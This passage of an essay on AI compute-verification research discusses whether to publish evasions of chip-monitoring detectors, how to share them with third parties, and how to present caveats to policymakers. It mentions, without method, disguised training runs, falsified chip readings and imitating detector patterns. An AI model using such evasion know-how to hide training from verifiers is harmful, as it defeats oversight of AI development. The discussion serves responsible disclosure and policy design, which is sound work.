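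Publishing everything also damages future tests, because an evasion is no longer a fair held-out test once designers have seen it. Arp and colleagues describe this problem in well-known security datasets and recommend also testing on more recent data. Red teams could keep some families of evasion private and replace them when they become known.

McCaslin and colleagues propose an arrangement in which a company leaves sensitive details out of its public report, gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. A verification team could similarly publish the detector, the honest workloads, and the kind, cost and detection rate of each evasion, and give working code for any unrepaired evasion only to the third party. A suitable body should be fairly easy to find in a domestic scheme, but two rival states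 may not trust the same one.

Researchers could also publish the chip readings from a disguised run without the code that produced them. Other teams could then test their classifiers on the readings, but couldn't check whether the hidden run had trained a useful model. Withholding the code reduces the risk of helping evaders, though a skilled one might still learn to imitate the pattern in the readings.

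### Do caveats make early work unusable?

A policymaker might object that all this detail makes early research useless. Officials often have a page and a few minutes, and a finding surrounded by qualifications can look like an admission of ignorance. If careful researchers write this way and companies selling monitoring equipment don't, the companies may have more influence. Governments might also conclude that verification is hopeless and stop funding it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list ease of explanation as an advantage of their mechanism because it could help win political support, and a long list of exceptions would weaken that advantage.

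The objection is right that long lists make it hard for a reader in a hurry to tell which limitations matter. Their report has 16 drawbacks and limitations, and it lists the possibility of falsified readings alongside a model-loading problem that they call small and fixable. Adding more caveats of equal prominence would make the report more complete but harder to use.

It is better to put a caveat in the headline only if it would change what the reader does. For the network limit, one sentence is enough: "On four chips, the limit caught the one low-communication training method we tried, but an operator could easily have falsified the readings." An engineer building the next version needs to know about the 15-second gap between readings, but it wouldn't change a policymaker's decision, so it can stay in the main text.

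Findings are also more useful when the report says which decision they support. The network experiment justifies funding a more secure prototype, and perhaps a voluntary trial with a company that wants to demonstrate compliance, but it does not justify signing a treaty that depends on the limit. An official can act immediately on the conclusion that a prototype is worth funding, whereas words such as "promising" or "viable" leave unclear whether the researchers recommend another experiment or a national programme.

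McCaslin and colleagues argue that thorough documentation helps governments avoid both too much caution and too little. That seems plausible for verification, where an overstated success could lead a state to accept a treaty it can't enforce, and an overstated failure could lead it to reject one it could enforce. But their argument is about the value of evidence, not how busy people read it. Researchers could test how officials read evidence by giving them different summaries of the same experiment and asking what each would fund, pilot or rely on in a treaty.
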